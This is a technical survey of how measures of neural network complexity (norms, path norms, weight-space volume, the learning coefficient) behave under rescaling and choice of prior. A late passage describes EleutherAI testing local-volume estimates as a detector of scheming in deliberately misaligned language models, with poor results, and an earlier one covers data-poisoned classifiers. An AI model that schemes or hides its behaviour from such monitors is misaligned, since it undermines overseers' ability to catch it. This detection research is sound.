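The even function needs a smaller norm than the lopsided one when each coefficient has one weight, the same norm when it has two, and a larger norm when it has three. All three networks can compute the same functions, and weight decay penalizes the norm during training in each of them. The smallest norm needed to compute a function can therefore support the claim that a given architecture with weight decay favors that function over another, but it cannot show that the function is simpler in itself.

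Depth has a similar effect in ReLU networks. In *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, Ongie, Willett and colleagues (2019) extend the formula for the norm needed to represent a function to functions of several inputs. Their version replaces the second derivative with the Radon transform, which gives a function's integrals over all hyperplanes in the input space. They use it to derive a depth separation, a case in which a shallower and a deeper network need very different norms to represent the same function.

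### Below a normalization layer

In a normalized layer, the smallest norm cannot distinguish one function from another. Batch normalization standardizes each unit's input over a batch of examples, so multiplying the incoming weights w by a positive α does not change the output. The same is true of layer normalization. One can therefore shrink w toward zero without changing the function, which makes the smallest norm zero, or as close to it as one likes, for every function. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (van Laarhoven, 2017) concludes that weight decay does not make the function of such a layer simpler.

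It changes the size of the training steps instead. If L(αw) = L(w) for every α, then the gradient at αw is 1/α times the gradient at w. A step with learning rate η is then smaller by the factor α, and the weights it acts on are longer by the same factor. Relative to weights of length 1, the step has the effective learning rate

η / ‖w‖².

At norm 10, a learning rate of 0.1 turns the weights only as far as 0.001 would at norm 1.

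The norm then settles at a value that reflects the training settings. As *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) notes, the gradient of such a weight list is always perpendicular to the list, because the loss does not change along it. By Pythagoras, every gradient step lengthens the weights. If G is the length of the gradient at norm 1, a step adds η²G²/‖w‖² to the squared norm. Weight decay, which multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, removes about 2ηλ‖w‖². The two balance when

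‖w‖⁴ = ηG² / (2λ).

The effective learning rate at this point is √(2ηλ)/G. Van Laarhoven's paper gives it as proportional to √(η/λ). This looks like a slip, because the paper also finds that the best learning rate is proportional to 1/λ, which requires the effective rate to depend on the product ηλ. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) describes the same balance as a ratio of gradient length to weight length, which approaches √(2λ/η) in all normalized layers.

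Real training need not stay at the balance point. Amin, Chang and Khanna (2026), in *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?*, solve a small normalized regression model exactly. They find that the balance point is unstable in this model, so a constant learning rate with weight decay leads to recurring swings.

Experiments support the step-size interpretation. van Laarhoven trained a network with four convolutional layers and batch normalization on CIFAR-10 over a grid of learning rates and decay strengths. Settings with roughly the same effective learning rate had roughly the same test error. When he reset the weights to length 1 after every step, the decay strength had almost no effect. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) tracked the effective learning rate of the first layer of a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100. Without weight decay, it fell by a factor of 10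 in the first 50 epochs, while with weight decay it stayed roughly constant between scheduled learning-rate reductions. The paper concludes that in networks with batch normalization, the effective learning rate explains nearly all of weight decay's benefit for generalization.

The total norm of a normalized network is therefore hard to interpret. In *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026), weight decay shrank two normalized layers much more than the output layer, which had no normalization after it. The total includes both kinds of layer, so a smaller total may only reflect stronger weight decay. Layer normalization adds a further difficulty because it cancels a rescaling of the whole weight matrix but not a change in the relative sizes of its rows.

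### Path norms

A different repair builds the norm from quantities that rescaling cannot change. Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015), in *Path-SGD*, use the path norm,

φ_p(θ) = ( Σ over paths of |θ₁θ₂…θ_d|^p )^(1/p),

where a path runs from an input to an output and θ₁, …, θ_d are the weights along it. With p = 2 it is the square root of the sum over routes in the earlier example with c. Rescaling leaves the product along every path unchanged, and so the norm as well.

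The path norm φ_p is also a minimum over rescalings, but of a different norm, the largest ℓ_p norm of any unit's incoming weights. Neyshabur and colleagues state that the minimum of this norm over all rescalings, raised to the power d, equals φ_p. In the two-weight network, the norm is max(|a|, |w|) and its minimum is √|aw|. Squaring that minimum gives |aw|, the product along the only path. The number of paths grows very quickly with depth, but the path norm can be computed with nested sums in a single forward pass.

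Networks that compute the same function can still have different path norms. With p = 2, splitting one unit into n equal copies, each with 1/n of its outgoing weight, divides the norm by √n without changing the function. Splitting does not change the norm with p = 1, but the networks with c = −1 and c = −100 both compute max(−x, 0) and have p = 1 path norms of 2 and 101.

Neyshabur and colleagues derived a training method from this norm, also called Path-SGD. They proved that rescaling the starting weights does not change the sequence of functions the method produces, and they tested it on four image data sets. They picked 2,000 hidden units at random, multiplied each one's incoming weights by a random factor, typically around 10, and divided its outgoing weights by the same factor. This left the starting function unchanged, but ordinary gradient descent and another method, AdaGrad, then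 performed far worse.

Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, turn the idea into a distance between networks. Let Φ(θ) be the list of all path products, including paths that start at a bias. If no weight has opposite signs in θ and θ′, the outputs of the two networks on input x differ by at most

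max(‖x‖_∞, 1) · ‖Φ(θ) − Φ(θ′)‖₁,

where ‖x‖_∞ is the largest entry of x in absolute value and ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values. Between (1, 1) and (0.1, 10) this distance is 0, as it should be, while the ordinary distance is about 9.

The condition on the signs is necessary. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have the same path product, but at x = 1 the two networks return 1 and 0. The distance can also be positive between networks that compute the same function. For example, it is 99 for c = −1 and c = −100. Gonon and colleagues cover skip connections, pooling and batch normalization but not attention, so their bound does not apply to transformers. A ResNet-18 has about 10⁵³ paths, according to Lebeurrier and colleagues, but the bound can be computed with two forward passes when one network comes from the other by deleting weights.

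### The Fisher–Rao norm

Liang, Poggio and colleagues (2017), in *Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks*, measure the weights with the Fisher information matrix I(θ) in place of the ordinary metric:

‖θ‖²_FR = θᵀ I(θ) θ = E[ (θ·∇ℓ)² ],

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on one example and E is the average over examples. Suppose a ReLU network has L hidden layers and no biases. Multiplying all its weights by c multiplies the output by c^(L+1), and differentiating this at c = 1 gives θ·∇f = (L + 1)f. For a network with one output, the chain rule then yields

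‖θ‖²_FR = (L + 1)² · E[ (f · ∂ℓ/∂f)² ].

The weights no longer appear on the right-hand side, so two networks of the same depth that compute the same function have the same Fisher–Rao norm, even if no symmetry connects them. The Fisher–Rao norm is equal for c = −1 and c = −100, whereas the path norm differs.

But the Fisher–Rao norm contains little information about the function's shape. For squared error, with outputs treated as the means of normal distributions with variance 1, it equals L + 1 times the root mean square of the network's output. A smooth function and a jagged one therefore have the same norm if their outputs have the same root mean square. If one uses the training labels instead of labels drawn from these distributions, ∂ℓ/∂f is zero at every perfect fit, and so is the norm.

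The norm also depends on the data, the loss and the depth. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* applies the formula to image classifiers, setting L + 1 to 21 for a ResNet-18 and 26 for a vision transformer. Even if the two networks had identical outputs, the transformer's norm would be about a quarter larger.

Liang and colleagues report that the Fisher–Rao norm tracks generalization. After training on CIFAR-10, it was 22.7 with the true labels and 36.0 with random labels, which a network can only memorize. The spectral norm, a product of the weight matrices' largest stretching factors, separated the two cases about as well (137 against 206), although unit rescaling can change it. In the comparison by Petzka and colleagues, however, the Fisher–Rao norm did worst.

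## The volume of weight space that yields a function

The Hessian trace, the squared norm and the path norm are computed from one setting of the weights, and each needs a correction before it describes the function. Volume is defined for the function, so it doesn't depend on which of the equivalent settings training reached. The definition needs a prior because, in ReLU networks, the ordinary volume of weight space that yields a function is infinite.

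### Ordinary volume

Take all settings of the two-weight network with positive weights whose slope aw lies within ε of 1. For a given a, the other weight can range from (1 − ε)/a to (1 + ε)/a, an interval of length 2ε/a. The area of this region between a = s and a = t is

∫ (2ε/a) da = 2ε · ln(t/s),

which grows without limit as t goes to infinity or s goes to zero. With ε = 0.01, every tenfold extension of the range of a adds about 0.046.

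Dinh and colleagues prove the same for a whole hidden layer by repeatedly rescaling a small region of weight space. In the two-weight network, the slope stays between 0.81 and 1.21 within a square of side 0.2 around (1, 1). Doubling w and halving a turns this square into a rectangle where w lies between 1.8 and 2.2 and a between 0.45 and 0.55. The rectangle has the same slopes and the same area of 0.04, and it does not overlap the square. Repeating the step gives infinitely many separate regions of area 0.04. They all belong to one connected region, since the weights can also be rescaled gradually.

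If the two layers have different numbers of weights, rescaling them can make the volume of even a small region arbitrarily large. A network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs has 78,400 weights into the hidden layer and 1,000 out of it. Doubling every incoming weight and halving every outgoing one multiplies the volume of any region by 2^77,400.

Counting only the points reachable from a setting in a straight line, without leaving the region, makes the area finite in the two-weight network, but in general the result still depends on the setting. Rescaling keeps straight lines straight, so in the larger network the straight-line region around the rescaled setting is also 2^77,400 times as large. Fan and colleagues point to an example in which rescaling leaves this volume unchanged. The two-weight network is another, because it has one weight on each side of the hidden unit and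 the two scaling factors cancel.

### What the prior decides

A prior makes the volume finite because it assigns little probability to very large weights, and both ends of the curve aw = 1 run off to very large weights. If a and w have independent Gaussian priors with standard deviation σ, adding up the prior density along the curve aw = k gives the density of the slope k,

p(k) = K₀(k/σ²) / (2πσ²).

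K₀ is a modified Bessel function that shrinks roughly like e^(−z) for large z and grows slowly, like −ln z, as z approaches zero. For a narrow prior the density therefore falls roughly like e^(−k/σ²). The smallest squared norm that yields slope k is 2k, and the Gaussian prior density at weights with that norm is e^(−k/σ²) times its value at zero. Volume under a narrow prior thus behaves much like the smallest norm, while a wide prior gives moderate slopes similar densities.

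The table compares the function with slope 2 to the function with slope 1.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Volume of slope 2 relative to slope 1, same absolute tolerance | Same, with a one-percent tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | 0.013 | 0.026 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 1.71 |

With the one-percent tolerance, widening the prior from 1 to 2 reverses the order of the two functions.

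The spread of the prior over weights also affected a volume-based error bound for real image classifiers. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, estimated the total volume of all functions that fit a training set and used it to calculate an upper bound on the error on new data. For a fully connected network and a prior with a spread of 10, the bound was 16.9% on MNIST and 18.8% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The true errors were 3.1% and 7.0%, so the bound ranked the two datasets correctly. With a spread of 1, the ranking was reversed. They also found that the trained weights had a spread about a tenth of that of the priors they had used. Bounds computed from this smaller spread exceeded 50%, which is uninformative for a choice between two classes.

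Converting the prior along with the coordinates keeps every volume the same, but a "uniform" or "standard Gaussian" prior in the new coordinates is usually a different prior. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) compares this to picking random points in the plane. If one picks points uniformly from a disk of radius 1, a quarter of them fall within radius ½. If one instead picks the radius and the angle uniformly, half of them do. The shape of the disk doesn't make either choice the correct one. For networks, the distribution of the starting weights is at least a real part of training, though engineers choose it to make training run smoothly.

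### The whole volume and the volume around one setting

The volume of a function includes everything along the curve, whereas the local volume around one setting includes only what lies nearby. In the two-weight network, with a standard Gaussian prior and a tolerance of 0.01, the function with slope 1 has a volume of 0.00134, and the straight-line region around (1, 1) contains about a third of it. The curve aw = 1 bends, so the region reaches only a short way along it. The region's share of the volume falls as the tolerance shrinks, to about 3% at a tolerance of 0.0001.

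A function with a small local volume can therefore still have a large total volume. Fan and colleagues make the same point about minima in general. Training could find a certain kind of solution because there are many separate minima of that kind, even if each is small.

Reordering a layer's hidden units gives separate regions of weight space that yield the same function. A layer of 1,024 distinct hidden units has 1,024! orderings, about 10^2640. If the prior treats all units alike, each ordering has the same probability, so the total volume is about 10^2640 times the volume of the region for one ordering. The same factor applies to every function that needs all 1,024 units to be different, so it cancels when the volumes of two such functions are compared.

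It does not cancel for functions that leave some units unused or duplicated. Suppose a function uses only 1,000 of the units and the other 24 are dead. Swapping dead units doesn't produce a new copy, so this function has 24! (about 6 × 10²³) times fewer copies. But each copy is much larger, because the incoming weights of the dead units can take any value.

Two hidden units are enough to see which effect wins in a simple case. Take

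f(x) = a₁ · max(w₁x, 0) + a₂ · max(w₂x, 0)

with standard Gaussian priors, and count a function as matched if the slopes for positive and for negative x are both right to within 0.01. To compute |x|, one unit has to respond to positive inputs and the other to negative inputs. Swapping them gives two copies, and their total volume is 3.6 × 10⁻⁶. To compute max(x, 0), one unit can do the work while the other, which responds to negative inputs, contributes almost nothing. Alternatively, both units respond to positive inputs and share the slope between them. The total volume is 9.7 × 10⁻⁴, about 270 times that of |x|, and 95% of it comes from units that share the slope. For those settings, a swap leads to another point in the same region, so there is no second copy to count.

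The function that needs fewer units has more volume here because spare units leave it more freedom. Counting permutations alone would have missed this.

### Measuring volume in larger networks

For networks of practical size, nobody can add up the prior over all the weight settings that compute a function. One way around this is to make the weights discrete, so that volume becomes a count of settings. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) uses small image classifiers in which every weight is either +1 or −1. The smallest has 75,958 weights, and so 2^75,958 possible settings. These networks have no rescaling symmetry, because their weights cannot be doubled.

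They sort the networks by how many training images and how many test images each one classifies correctly, and estimate how many networks fall into each group. The method, called Wang–Landau sampling, is a random walk through weight space. At each step it flips a few weights and accepts the change with probability

min(1, g(current group) / g(proposed group)),

where g is the current estimate of a group's size. After every step it raises the estimate for the group where it stands, which makes it more likely to leave. Once the walk has visited all groups about equally often, the increases are made smaller, and the process repeats until the estimates settle. Among the networks that classify all training images correctly, the numbers fall off rapidly on either side of the most common test accuracy. A random network that fits the training data would therefore almost certainly have a test accuracy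 close to this peak. These volumes belong to whole groups of functions with the same accuracies, and the training sets had at most 600 images.

Scherlis and Belrose can handle much larger networks because they measure only the local volume. The straight-line region in which predictions stay close to those of the trained network, the anchor, is star-shaped, so one number per direction describes it completely, namely the distance r(u) from the anchor to the edge in direction u. For n weights, the ordinary volume is

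(surface of the unit sphere / n) · average of r(u)ⁿ over all directions.

To estimate the volume, one draws random directions u, finds each r(u) by trial and error, and averages r(u)ⁿ. Scherlis and Belrose replace r(u)ⁿ with an integral of the initialization prior along the ray, which stays finite even where r(u) is infinite.

In high dimensions, the largest distance in the sample determines the average. With a million weights, raising the distances to the millionth power turns a one percent difference between them into a factor of about 10^4321. A random sample almost always misses the directions that contribute most to the true average.

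For example, a high-dimensional ellipsoid might have half of its axes of length 1 and half of length 100. A random direction has components along all the axes, and the short axes limit the distance to the boundary, so nearly every measured distance is close to 1.41. But the ellipsoid has the same volume as a ball of radius 10, the geometric mean of the axes. With 4,810 dimensions, the number of weights in the smallest network that Scherlis and Belrose tested, an estimate based on these distances would be too small by a factor of more than 10^4000.

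To fix this, they sample flat directions more often and correct for the extra sampling. They multiply each random direction by a matrix P that stretches it where the loss is flat, then divide by the appropriate power of the stretched length. For a perfect ellipsoid, a P proportional to the inverse square root of the Hessian gives the exact volume from a single sample. For large networks, they approximate this P with numbers that the Adam optimizer already keeps for each weight. The method raised the estimates well above those from plain sampling. In the smallest network, the full Hessian of the KL divergence barely helped, while its diagonal alone helped a lot, and they don't know why.

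The chance of overestimating the volume by m orders of magnitude is at most one in 10^m, while underestimates by thousands of orders of magnitude are normal, so a higher estimate is nearly always more accurate. The published numbers are therefore lower bounds on the local volume, and Scherlis and Belrose acknowledge that it is unclear how close these bounds are to the true values. The difference between two networks' lower bounds can be larger or smaller than the true difference between their volumes.

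Their figure for Pythia 31M, one in 10 to the power 360 million, is equivalent to about 1.2 billion bits, or about 39 bits for each of the model's roughly 31 million weights. Computers commonly store a weight in 32 bits or fewer. Some of the excess may be real, since a weight that training has moved five standard deviations away from zero adds 18 bits for the distance alone. The rest presumably comes from the downward bias of the volume estimate.

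The missing permutations barely affect the estimate at this scale. Counting them for a hundred layers of 1,024 units would change the exponent by 264,000, less than a tenth of a percent of 360 million. The tolerance matters more. In Pythia, the estimated volume grows roughly as the tolerance to the power n/2, so a tenfold looser tolerance lowers the exponent by about 15 million. The learning coefficient measures how fast the volume shrinks as the tolerance tightens.

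### Poisoned networks

If simple functions have large volumes and also generalize better, a network that generalizes badly should have a small local volume. Scherlis and Belrose tested this on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 3.4 million weights. They "poisoned" one network, as Huang and colleagues had done earlier, by adding a loss term that rewarded bad predictions on a separate set of images. The poisoned network still fit its normal training data but did worse on new images.

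At the end of training, the poisoned network had a smaller estimated local volume than the normal network, with and without the improved sampling. This held even when the researchers compared predictions only on the normal training images, on which the two networks behave alike. The result suggests that a local measurement can reveal something about a network that its behavior on those images does not. But the poisoned network had the larger local volume for much of training. Scherlis and Belrose explain that the poisoning at first only held the network back, with worse losses on the training, held-out validation and poison images. Its local volume fell below the normal network's at around 30,000 steps, when the losses on the validation and poison images also diverged strongly from each other. The normal network's estimate without the improved sampling also depended on one unusually large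 sample.

Fan and colleagues found the same pattern with plain sampling when they added mislabeled images to the MNIST and CIFAR-10 training data. Even a few percent of such images noticeably reduced the volume, except in some CIFAR-10 runs with few mislabeled images. Adding correctly labeled images also reduced the volume, but those networks generalized better. In both cases the network had to fit more images, which fewer settings of its weights can do. Scherlis and Belrose report that the local volume of Pythia 31M also falls throughout training. These results fit the view that local volume measures how much a network has learned, whether or not what it learned is right.

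Scherlis and Belrose hoped that such estimates could eventually help detect scheming or other hidden behavior. Their research group, EleutherAI, later tried this on a benchmark of language models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. The group expected a strategizing model's behavior to change more when its weights were disturbed. But when the weights were changed at random, the misaligned models on average deviated slightly less from their normal behavior than the aligned ones. The method separated the two groups poorly, whereas random changes to the models' internal activations separated them well.

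The group also used local volume to flag unusual inputs. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, flagging inputs with small local volumes scored 0.38, a more elaborate version scored 0.57, and a method based on activations scored 0.76. EleutherAI said it was not planning further research in this direction. These results count against local volume as a practical detector, but the tests covered one estimator and one kind of artificial misalignment, so they don't rule out a better measure.

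### From volume to description length

An efficient code based on the prior can represent a function of volume P(f) in about −log₂ P(f) bits, because it gives shorter codes to more probable functions. In the example with two hidden units, max(x, 0) takes about 10 bits and |x| about 18.

Drawing random weights until the network computes max(x, 0) takes about 1,000 attempts on average, and about 280,000 for |x|. Pakman and colleagues summarize earlier work that relates this number of attempts to generalization. A learner that guesses at random until it fits the data has in effect chosen among about 1/P(f) functions. By a standard result of learning theory, the number of training examples it needs then grows with log(1/P(f)), the description length. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2021) investigates whether gradient descent behaves like such a learner, which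 this result doesn't establish.

The code based on the prior is only one way to describe a function. Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), is the length of the shortest program that computes f in any way at all. The two are connected by a simple argument. A program can contain a description of the network architecture and the prior, work out the code for all functions, and then read the codeword of f. The length of this program is −log₂ P(f) plus a constant C for the description of the architecture and the prior. The shortest program cannot be longer, so K(f) ≤ −log₂ P(f) + C, or

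P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + C).

Functions with large volume must therefore be simple. The constant C matters because the bound is informative only if the architecture is much easier to describe than the function.

Nobody can compute K(f) in general. In practice, researchers replace it with a computable substitute, such as the length of the function's outputs after compression, and fit two constants a and b:

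P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) − b).

Valle Pérez and colleagues list further conditions for using the bound. There must be many more weight settings than functions. The map from weights to functions must be nonlinear, and it must not mainly produce pseudorandom functions, whose outputs look complex even though a short program generates them.

Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, point out that only the version of the bound with the true K(f) has a rigorous proof, and only for sufficiently complex functions. The bound also does not show whether a network favors some functions over others, and implies only that any strong preference is for simple functions.

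### Evidence from random networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues tested the bound on a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, and one binary output. It has 128 possible inputs, so there are 2^128 possible functions. They sampled up to 10 billion random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared. All the frequent functions had outputs that compress well, and their Boolean formulas tended to be short. The choice of prior had little effect on the overall distribution of frequencies.

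They estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. Their 10 billion samples can directly show only about ten of these, so they estimate the rest by extending a curve that fits the observed part well.

For a larger network, they drew 250 random weight settings and recorded how each network labeled 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Labelings with higher estimated probability were simpler, in the sense that small changes to an image flipped its label less often. The total volume of the functions that fit a training set shrank by many orders of magnitude as the researchers replaced more of the correct labels with random ones. Both experiments rely on an approximation that treats the network as infinitely wide, which agreed well with direct counting in a test on ten images.

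Mingard and colleagues proved that even a perceptron, the simplest neural network, is more likely to compute some functions than others when its weights are drawn at random. Their perceptron has n inputs that are each 0 or 1, and it returns 1 if their weighted sum is positive. If the prior on each weight is symmetric around zero, the number of the 2ⁿ possible inputs that get the output 1 is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1, so each value has probability 2⁻ⁿ.

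With two-dimensional inputs, one can check this by hand. If both weights are positive, three of the four inputs get a 1, and if both are negative, none do. If the signs differ, one input gets a 1 when the negative weight is larger in size, and two do when the positive weight is larger. The four sign patterns are equally likely, and when the signs differ, either weight is equally likely to be the larger in size, so each count from 0 to 3 has probability ¼.

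For seven inputs, the function that always returns 0 is the only one with a count of 0, so it has a volume of 1/128. Seven functions have a count of 1 and split the same probability, and far more functions share each count in the middle. Functions with lopsided outputs therefore have more volume on average. The result holds for any symmetric prior, but the prior's shape affects how the probability divides among functions with the same count. A uniform prior favored simple functions less than a Gaussian one did. Mingard and colleagues also prove that, in very wide networks, adding ReLU layers strengthens the bias toward lopsided outputs.

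Lopsided outputs are only one kind of simplicity, but the proof is valuable because it derives the preference instead of assuming it. Pakman and colleagues describe 2025 work by Mingard and others in which the probability of a function again fell roughly exponentially with measures of its complexity. In networks modified to behave chaotically, the preference for simple functions was weaker and generalization was worse.

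Which functions have large volumes also depends on the architecture. Teney and colleagues evaluated random networks on a grid of inputs and measured how rapidly the outputs vary. ReLU networks almost always computed slowly varying functions, whatever their depth and the size of their weights. With tanh or sine activations, the functions became much more complex as depth or weight size grew. Residual connections and layer normalization kept complexity down, while multiplying two signals together, as gated units do, raised it. They also built a network in which all frequencies are equally likely. Its random functions looked like noise, and it was practically useless for learning. So functions with large volumes tend to be simple in common architectures, but not in every network that can be built.

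EleutherAI tried to reproduce some of these findings with the local-volume estimator. It varied depth, activation function and weight size, but did not find the expected smaller local volumes where Teney and colleagues had found more complex functions. When it trained networks on modular addition, ReLU and GELU networks had similar local volumes, yet more of the GELU networks learned to generalize. The evidence that volume tracks simplicity thus comes mostly from whole volumes in small networks, and the attempt to extend it to local volumes has failed so far.

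### Simple functions with small volume

The bound limits the volume of complex functions from above, but puts no lower limit on the volume of simple ones. A code based on the network's prior is one way to describe a function, so a function with a short code of this kind also has a short program. The converse can fail, because a short program may compute the function in a way that the network cannot easily implement.

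The exclusive-or of two inputs, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, is a simple function. But a perceptron cannot compute it with any weights, so its volume in the perceptron's weight space is zero. The two-weight network can compute 1,000 · max(x, 0), but with a standard Gaussian prior and a one-percent tolerance, that function's volume is about 10⁻⁴³². The function 1.37 · max(x, 0) takes at least as many symbols to write, and its volume is about 0.001.

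For programs instead of networks, the relation does hold in both directions. Levin's coding theorem states that when a universal computer runs on random bits, it produces an output x with probability 2^(−K(x)), up to a constant factor. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) studied other kinds of input–output maps and found many simple outputs with low probability. It concludes that the connection between complexity and probability is considerably weaker than in Levin's theorem.

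Outputs far below the bound are nevertheless rare in a random sample. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) reports that the further an output lies below the bound, the simpler the inputs that produce it. Most inputs are complex, so the total probability of these outputs is limited. In a network, the inputs of the map are the weights, so a random setting of the weights will usually compute a function whose volume is close to the bound. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) accordingly uses the bound as an estimate of the probability, while noting that the true value is far lower for many outputs.

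This shortcut is reasonable for functions found by random sampling, but much less safe for a function chosen in advance for its short description. The bound allows such a function to have a tiny volume, so one has to measure the volume for the particular architecture.

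## The learning coefficient: how fast volume shrinks near a minimum

A volume depends on the tolerance, and in the earlier examples a different tolerance could reverse which of two functions had the larger volume. Singular learning theory is instead based on how quickly the volume shrinks as the tolerance tightens. Sumio Watanabe developed it as a theory of Bayesian statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions.

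Let θ* be a minimum, and let V(c) be the volume of the weight settings near θ* whose loss exceeds L(θ*) by less than c. As c goes to zero,

V(c) ≈ C · c^λ · (ln 1/c)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, C is a positive constant, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. When m is 1, the logarithm disappears, and making the tolerance 100 times smaller makes the volume 100^λ times smaller. Watanabe defined λ for the whole weight space. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) introduced the version for a single minimum. Watanabe's λ is the smallest of these local values among the best weight settings.

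### Counting the directions that matter

Suppose the Hessian at θ* has full rank, with eigenvalues h₁, …, h_N for N weights. Close to θ* the loss rises by ½(h₁u₁² + … + h_N u_N²), where uᵢ is the step along direction i. The settings with excess loss below c then form an ellipsoid with half-axes √(2c/hᵢ). Its volume is

B · (2c)^(N/2) / √(h₁h₂…h_N),

where B is the volume of the unit ball in N dimensions. So λ is N/2, and the curvature appears only in the constant. Two minima of this kind have the same λ, however sharp one of them is.

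Each direction in which the loss rises quadratically contributes a factor of c^½ to the volume. A direction in which the loss rises only like u⁴ contributes c^¼, and one in which it doesn't change contributes no factor. Degenerate minima therefore have λ below N/2. In the two-weight network, an excess loss of c corresponds to a slope error of ε = √(2c), so the area 2ε · ln(t/s) along the curve aw = 1 is proportional to √c. This gives λ = ½, although N/2 is 1. λ is the same at (1, 1) and (0.1, 10), although the Hessian traces there are 2 and 100.01.

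Directions can also interact. In an example from Lau and colleagues, the loss is w₁²w₂⁴ and λ at the origin is ¼. Changing either weight alone from the origin leaves the loss at zero, and the loss rises only when both weights are nonzero.

### An example with two exponents

A network with one linear hidden unit and two outputs, a₁wx and a₂wx, has three weights, so N/2 is 1.5. Suppose we train it on the single input x = 1 with half the squared error as the loss.

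If the target is (1, 0), then for a given w the pair (a₁, a₂) must lie in a disk of radius √(2c)/w around (1/w, 0). The disk has area 2πc/w². Integrating this area from w = 1 to w = 2 gives a volume of πc, so λ is 1. The data determine two numbers, and the remaining direction rescales w against a₁ and a₂.

If the target is (0, 0), the condition becomes w²(a₁² + a₂²) < 2c. When w is close to zero, any moderate a₁ and a₂ now satisfy it. The volume of the solutions with |w| ≤ 1 and a₁² + a₂² ≤ 1 is 4π√(2c) − 4πc. For small c the square-root term dominates, so λ is ½.

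| Excess loss below | Volume for target (1, 0) | Volume for target (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.176 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0178 |

Tightening the tolerance 100-fold cuts the volume 100-fold for one target and about 10-fold for the other, which correspond to exponents of 1 and about 1/2. Aoyagi's formula for deep linear networks, which Lau and colleagues reproduce, gives the same exponents.

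With the zero target, λ can also differ between weight settings that compute the same function. The settings w = 1, a₁ = a₂ = 0 and w = 0, a₁ = 1 both return zero for every input. Near the first, both outgoing weights have to stay near zero while w is free, so λ is 1. Near the second, only w has to stay near zero, so λ is ½. The local λ therefore fails the strictest of the three conditions from the beginning, that equal functions get equal values. Taking the smallest local λ among all the settings that compute a function gives one number for that function.

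The learning coefficient λ also depends on the data. If the two-weight network is trained only on negative inputs, its loss is constant around (1, 1), so λ is zero there.

### Why coordinates and priors drop out

A smooth, invertible change of coordinates multiplies the volume of each small piece of weight space by a factor, the determinant of the map's derivatives. Near θ* this factor lies between two positive constants k₁ and k₂, so the new volume Ṽ satisfies

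k₁V(c) ≤ Ṽ(c) ≤ k₂V(c).

The exponent λ is the limit of ln V(c) / ln c as c goes to zero. Multiplying V(c) by a factor that stays between two positive constants changes ln V(c) by a bounded amount, while ln c goes to minus infinity, so λ stays the same. Multiplying both a and w by 3, for instance, multiplies every volume by 9 and leaves the exponent at ½. A smooth prior that is positive at θ* also multiplies volumes by such a factor, so it leaves λ unchanged too. Lau and colleagues stress that this argument works only for the exponent, and that V(c) itself changes at every tolerance.

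Rescaling also leaves the learning coefficient unchanged, because it maps the surroundings of (1, 1) smoothly onto the surroundings of (0.1, 10) and back without changing the loss. The learning coefficient is therefore invariant to both coordinate changes and these symmetries, without requiring a choice of metric. None of the corrected flatness measures has all of these properties.

Requiring the map to be invertible excludes some rewritings. If we stored the two slopes of the example as separate weights, k₁ and k₂, in place of a₁w and a₂w, λ would be 1 for both targets. The products a₁w and a₂w can reach the same slopes, but they send every weight setting with w = 0 to the same point, so the network with the hidden unit is a different architecture with its own λ. Depth has a related effect. In randomly drawn linear networks, Lau and colleagues found that λ tended to fall as layers were added,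 even though the number of weights rose.

### What λ decides for a Bayesian learner

A Bayesian learner starts from a prior over weights and multiplies it by how well each setting predicts the n training examples. A setting with loss L per example gets the factor e^(−nL). The total weight that the learner gives to the region around θ* is the integral of these products, and its negative logarithm is the free energy F. For large n,

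F ≈ n·L(θ*) + λ·ln n.

The second term comes from the volume. An excess loss of c multiplies a parameter setting's contribution by e^(−nc), so settings with an excess loss well above 1/n contribute little. The remaining settings have a volume of about V(1/n), or n^(−λ), and the negative logarithm of this volume is λ·ln n.

The posterior favors the region with the lower free energy. Suppose one solution has a loss that is lower by 0.01 per example but a λ that is higher by 60. With 10,000 examples, the better fit lowers its free energy by 100, but the larger λ raises it by 60 · ln 10,000, about 553, so the posterior favors the other solution. With 100,000 examples the figures are 1,000 and 691, and the posterior favors the better fit. The switch happens at around 67,000 examples. If two solutions fit equally well, the posterior favors the one with the smaller λ, which is why *Patterning* (2026)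 describes λ as determining the algorithm that the posterior favors among alternatives with equal loss.

### Why λ is not the length of a program

Specifying a region of volume V(c) takes about −log₂ V(c) bits, so halving an already small tolerance c adds about λ bits. This resembles the description length of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) makes the link rigorous by extending the minimum description length principle to models like neural networks. It proves that there is a code that describes first the model and then the data, with an excess length that involves λ.

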